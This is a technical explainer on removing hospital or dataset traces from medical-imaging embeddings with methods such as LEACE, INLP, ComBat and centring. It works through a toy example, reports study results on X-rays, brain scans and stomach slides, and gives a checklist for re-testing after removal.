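Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. Being scanned at hospital A instead of B adds (4, 3), and being ill adds (0, 5). If both hospitals have equally many ill and healthy patients, their averages differ by (4, 3), so the analyst removes that direction. For an ill patient at B, whose embedding is (0, 5), the calculation is

$$(0,5)-\frac{0\times4+5\times3}{4^2+3^2}\,(4,3)=(-2.4,\ 3.2)$$

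The last column of the table shows what happens if 90% of patients at A and 10% at B are ill. The hospital averages then differ by (4, 3) + 0.8 × (0, 5) = (4, 7), so the analyst removes a different direction.

| Patient | Original embedding | After projection, equal disease rates | After projection, rates of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Healthy, A | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (1.7, −1.0) |
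| Ill, B | (0, 5) | (−2.4, 3.2) | (−2.2, 1.2) |
| Ill, A | (4, 8) | (−2.4, 3.2) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

With equal rates, the projection makes the hospitals indistinguishable but shrinks the distance between ill and healthy patients from 5 to 4, because the two directions are not perpendicular. If patients scatter around these points with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, the best possible AUC within a hospital falls from 0.96 to 0.92. Centring would keep the distance at 5, because it shifts all of a hospital's patients by the same amount and doesn't remove a direction.

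With unequal rates, the result is much worse. The distance between ill and healthy patients at the same hospital falls to 2.5. Healthy patients from A and B are still 2.0 apart, so anyone who knows a patient is healthy can make a good guess at the hospital. Ill patients at A are now only 0.5 from healthy patients at B, and these two groups account for 81% of the pairs that determine the AUC. LEACE would put the points in different places but leave a linear classifier with the same information.

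He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when disease rates differ. If a transformation gives two sources the same average and preserves a linear disease signal, some linear trace of the source must remain among patients with the same label. When illness has the same effect in both sources, the gap between the most common pairs is multiplied by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the difference in disease rates. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5.

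The problem appeared in a test on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube used to treat it. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear pneumothorax classifier from 0.907 to 0.731. But among X-rays with the same diagnosis, other classifiers could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

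He and colleagues then modified LEACE to remove the directions that reveal the tube within each diagnosis, leaving the link between tube and diagnosis alone. The pneumothorax AUC was 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect as after ordinary LEACE (0.767). This version needs enough samples of every combination of tube and diagnosis, but only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax.

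### Removing site from brain scans

Rahbar tried INLP and ComBat on the brain-scan embeddings that revealed the site. INLP lowered the chance-corrected site score from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to zero. Neither significantly improved predictions of sex or autism at held-out sites. For sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 without removal, 0.626 after INLP and 0.616 after ComBat. Rahbar attributes this to the embeddings containing little clinical information to begin with.

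Removal seriously harmed performance on a second task, outlining brain structures. The network processes a scan in five stages, and a decoder that Rahbar trained on data from two sites turns the stages' outputs into an outline. The Dice score measures how well this outline overlaps a reference outline, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Directions removed | Dice at held-out sites |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
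| Site directions, last stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
| Equally many random directions | 0.83 |

Dice fell most for structures deep in the brain, dropping from 0.88 to 0.04 for the thalamus but only from 0.89 to 0.79 for cerebral white matter. Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry information about site also carry information about anatomy. The comparison with random directions supports this, though the site directions may also account for more of the variation in the features. Part of the loss may arise because the decoder was trained on unaltered features. The decoder already reached 0.84 at sites outside its training data, so there was little loss at new sites to repair.

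Luu and Tuchinov tested Rahbar's explanation using the type of MRI scan, which the embeddings clearly do contain. They tried INLP, LEACE, CORAL (which matches each dataset's averages and covariances to those of the training data) and adversarial training (which alters the features until a classifier can no longer recognise the dataset). None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved recognition of scan types in an unseen dataset, and seven made it significantly worse. The table gives balanced accuracies for LEACE.

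| Network | Dataset, before and after | Scan type in training datasets, before and after | Scan type after removing random directions | Scan type in unseen dataset, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.72, 0.70 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.93, 0.05 | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| BrainFM | 0.93, 0.23 | 0.89, 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.55, 0.54 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.50, 0.44 |

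A lack of useful information can't explain these results. The networks represent scan types differently in each dataset, so some of the directions that identify the dataset also distinguish scan types, and LEACE removes them. Correction did help when predicting sex from the 26 simple image measurements, the only case where centring had helped. CORAL raised balanced accuracy to 0.65, slightly more than centring did.

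### Centring stomach slides by hospital

Vanchhay and colleagues centred embeddings of 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals, then trained cancer classifiers on every set of four hospitals and tested them on the fifth. A classifier that predicts a slide's hospital from its 15 nearest neighbours was right for 91.0% of slides before centring and 70.9% afterwards. Always naming the largest hospital would be right for 52%, so centring removed about half of the classifier's advantage over that baseline.

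The effect on diagnosis was small. The table shows the AUC averaged over the five held-out hospitals for four ways of combining a slide's patches.

| Classifier | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over patches | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| Attention-weighted average (ABMIL) | 0.827 | 0.836 |
| Three-level network (CHIME-MIL) | 0.820 | 0.827 |
| Several attention branches (ACMIL) | 0.839 | 0.837 |

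Only the first gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no classifier improved significantly when the researchers ranked all the hospitals' slides together. Their tests resampled slides within these five hospitals, so they provide little evidence about whether centring would help at another hospital. For CHIME-MIL, centring helped at four hospitals and hurt at one, which could easily happen by chance.

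Centring also reduced performance only slightly, probably because the hospitals had fairly similar disease rates, with 29% to 49% of each hospital's slides malignant. Ten unlabelled slides were enough to estimate a new hospital's average. Using the average of the four training hospitals instead lowered CHIME-MIL's AUC by only 0.002, so precise centring of the new hospital mattered little.

The researchers also tried matching the hospitals' covariances and whitening each hospital's data separately. These methods cut hospital recognition further, to 57–59%, but gave a lower AUC for cancer than plain centring. Lower hospital recognition therefore did not reliably indicate which correction would work best.

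### Why removal can fail unnoticed

Running the source probe again after removal is the usual check, but it can give false reassurance. A linear probe tested on the same data used to fit LEACE will always have an AUC of 0.5, because the method guarantees that result on that data. He et al. got this result for every pair of attributes in a collection of celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

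Nonlinear traces survive because linear methods only equalise averages. Suppose one number in an embedding is always 0 at hospital A but is equally likely to be −1 or 1 at hospital B. Both averages are 0. A linear classifier can't fully separate the hospitals, but a network that squares the number can. Ravfogel and colleagues found nonlinear traces of gender in word embeddings after 35 rounds of INLP. A linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

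Retraining can also bring the shortcut back through other features, as happened when brightness replaced the hospital code. The probe for the deleted feature will not detect this, because the model now uses a different one.

An eraser can make a model rely on something it previously ignored. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) started with classifiers that did not use the attribute to be erased. In one experiment, the task was to detect number words, and the attribute was sentence length. Long sentences usually contained number words, so the classifier that INLP trained to recognise length also learned to use number words. Removing the length classifier's direction mixed information about length with information about number words.

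When the two labels agreed for 80% of sentences, by the time the model's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length altered its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. With more rounds, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. An analyst using the erasure test would have wrongly concluded that the original model relied on length. Kumar and colleagues prove that using a probe can lead to this mistake even when the attribute's own features identify it perfectly. Adversarial training did no better in their experiments, and it too made a clean classifier start using the attribute.

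### Re-testing after each removal

The re-test has to cover the source, the label and the features that might replace the one removed:

1. Fit the removal method on the training sources only, apply it, and retrain the model that predicts the label.
2. Probe for the source again with linear and nonlinear classifiers, using samples that neither the removal method nor the probe has seen. Repeat this separately for each label.
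3. Repeat the swap or erasure test on the retrained model, including features that correlate with the one removed.
4. Score the model on held-out sources. Compare it with the original model and with models trained after several random removals of the same size.
5. Check the samples that contradict the association between source and label, such as ill patients at B and healthy patients at A.

For the last step, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

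$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{\text{Acc}}{\text{Acc}^{*}}\right|$$

$\text{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy on the contradicting samples, and $\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy on those samples of a model that can't have learned the association, for example because it was trained on data from only one hospital. If these are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. With only 20 contradicting patients in the two-hospital example, the estimate would be very rough.

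The analyst should decide whether to keep the removal based on the model's score on held-out sources. If that score doesn't improve even though the source probe's accuracy falls to chance, the analyst has no predictive reason to prefer the altered model. If the score falls further than it does after random removals, the method has probably removed useful information, and the analyst could try erasing the source within each label instead. If the score improves but a nonlinear probe can still predict the source, the removal was worthwhile, and the remaining traces are a reason to keep testing on more sources.
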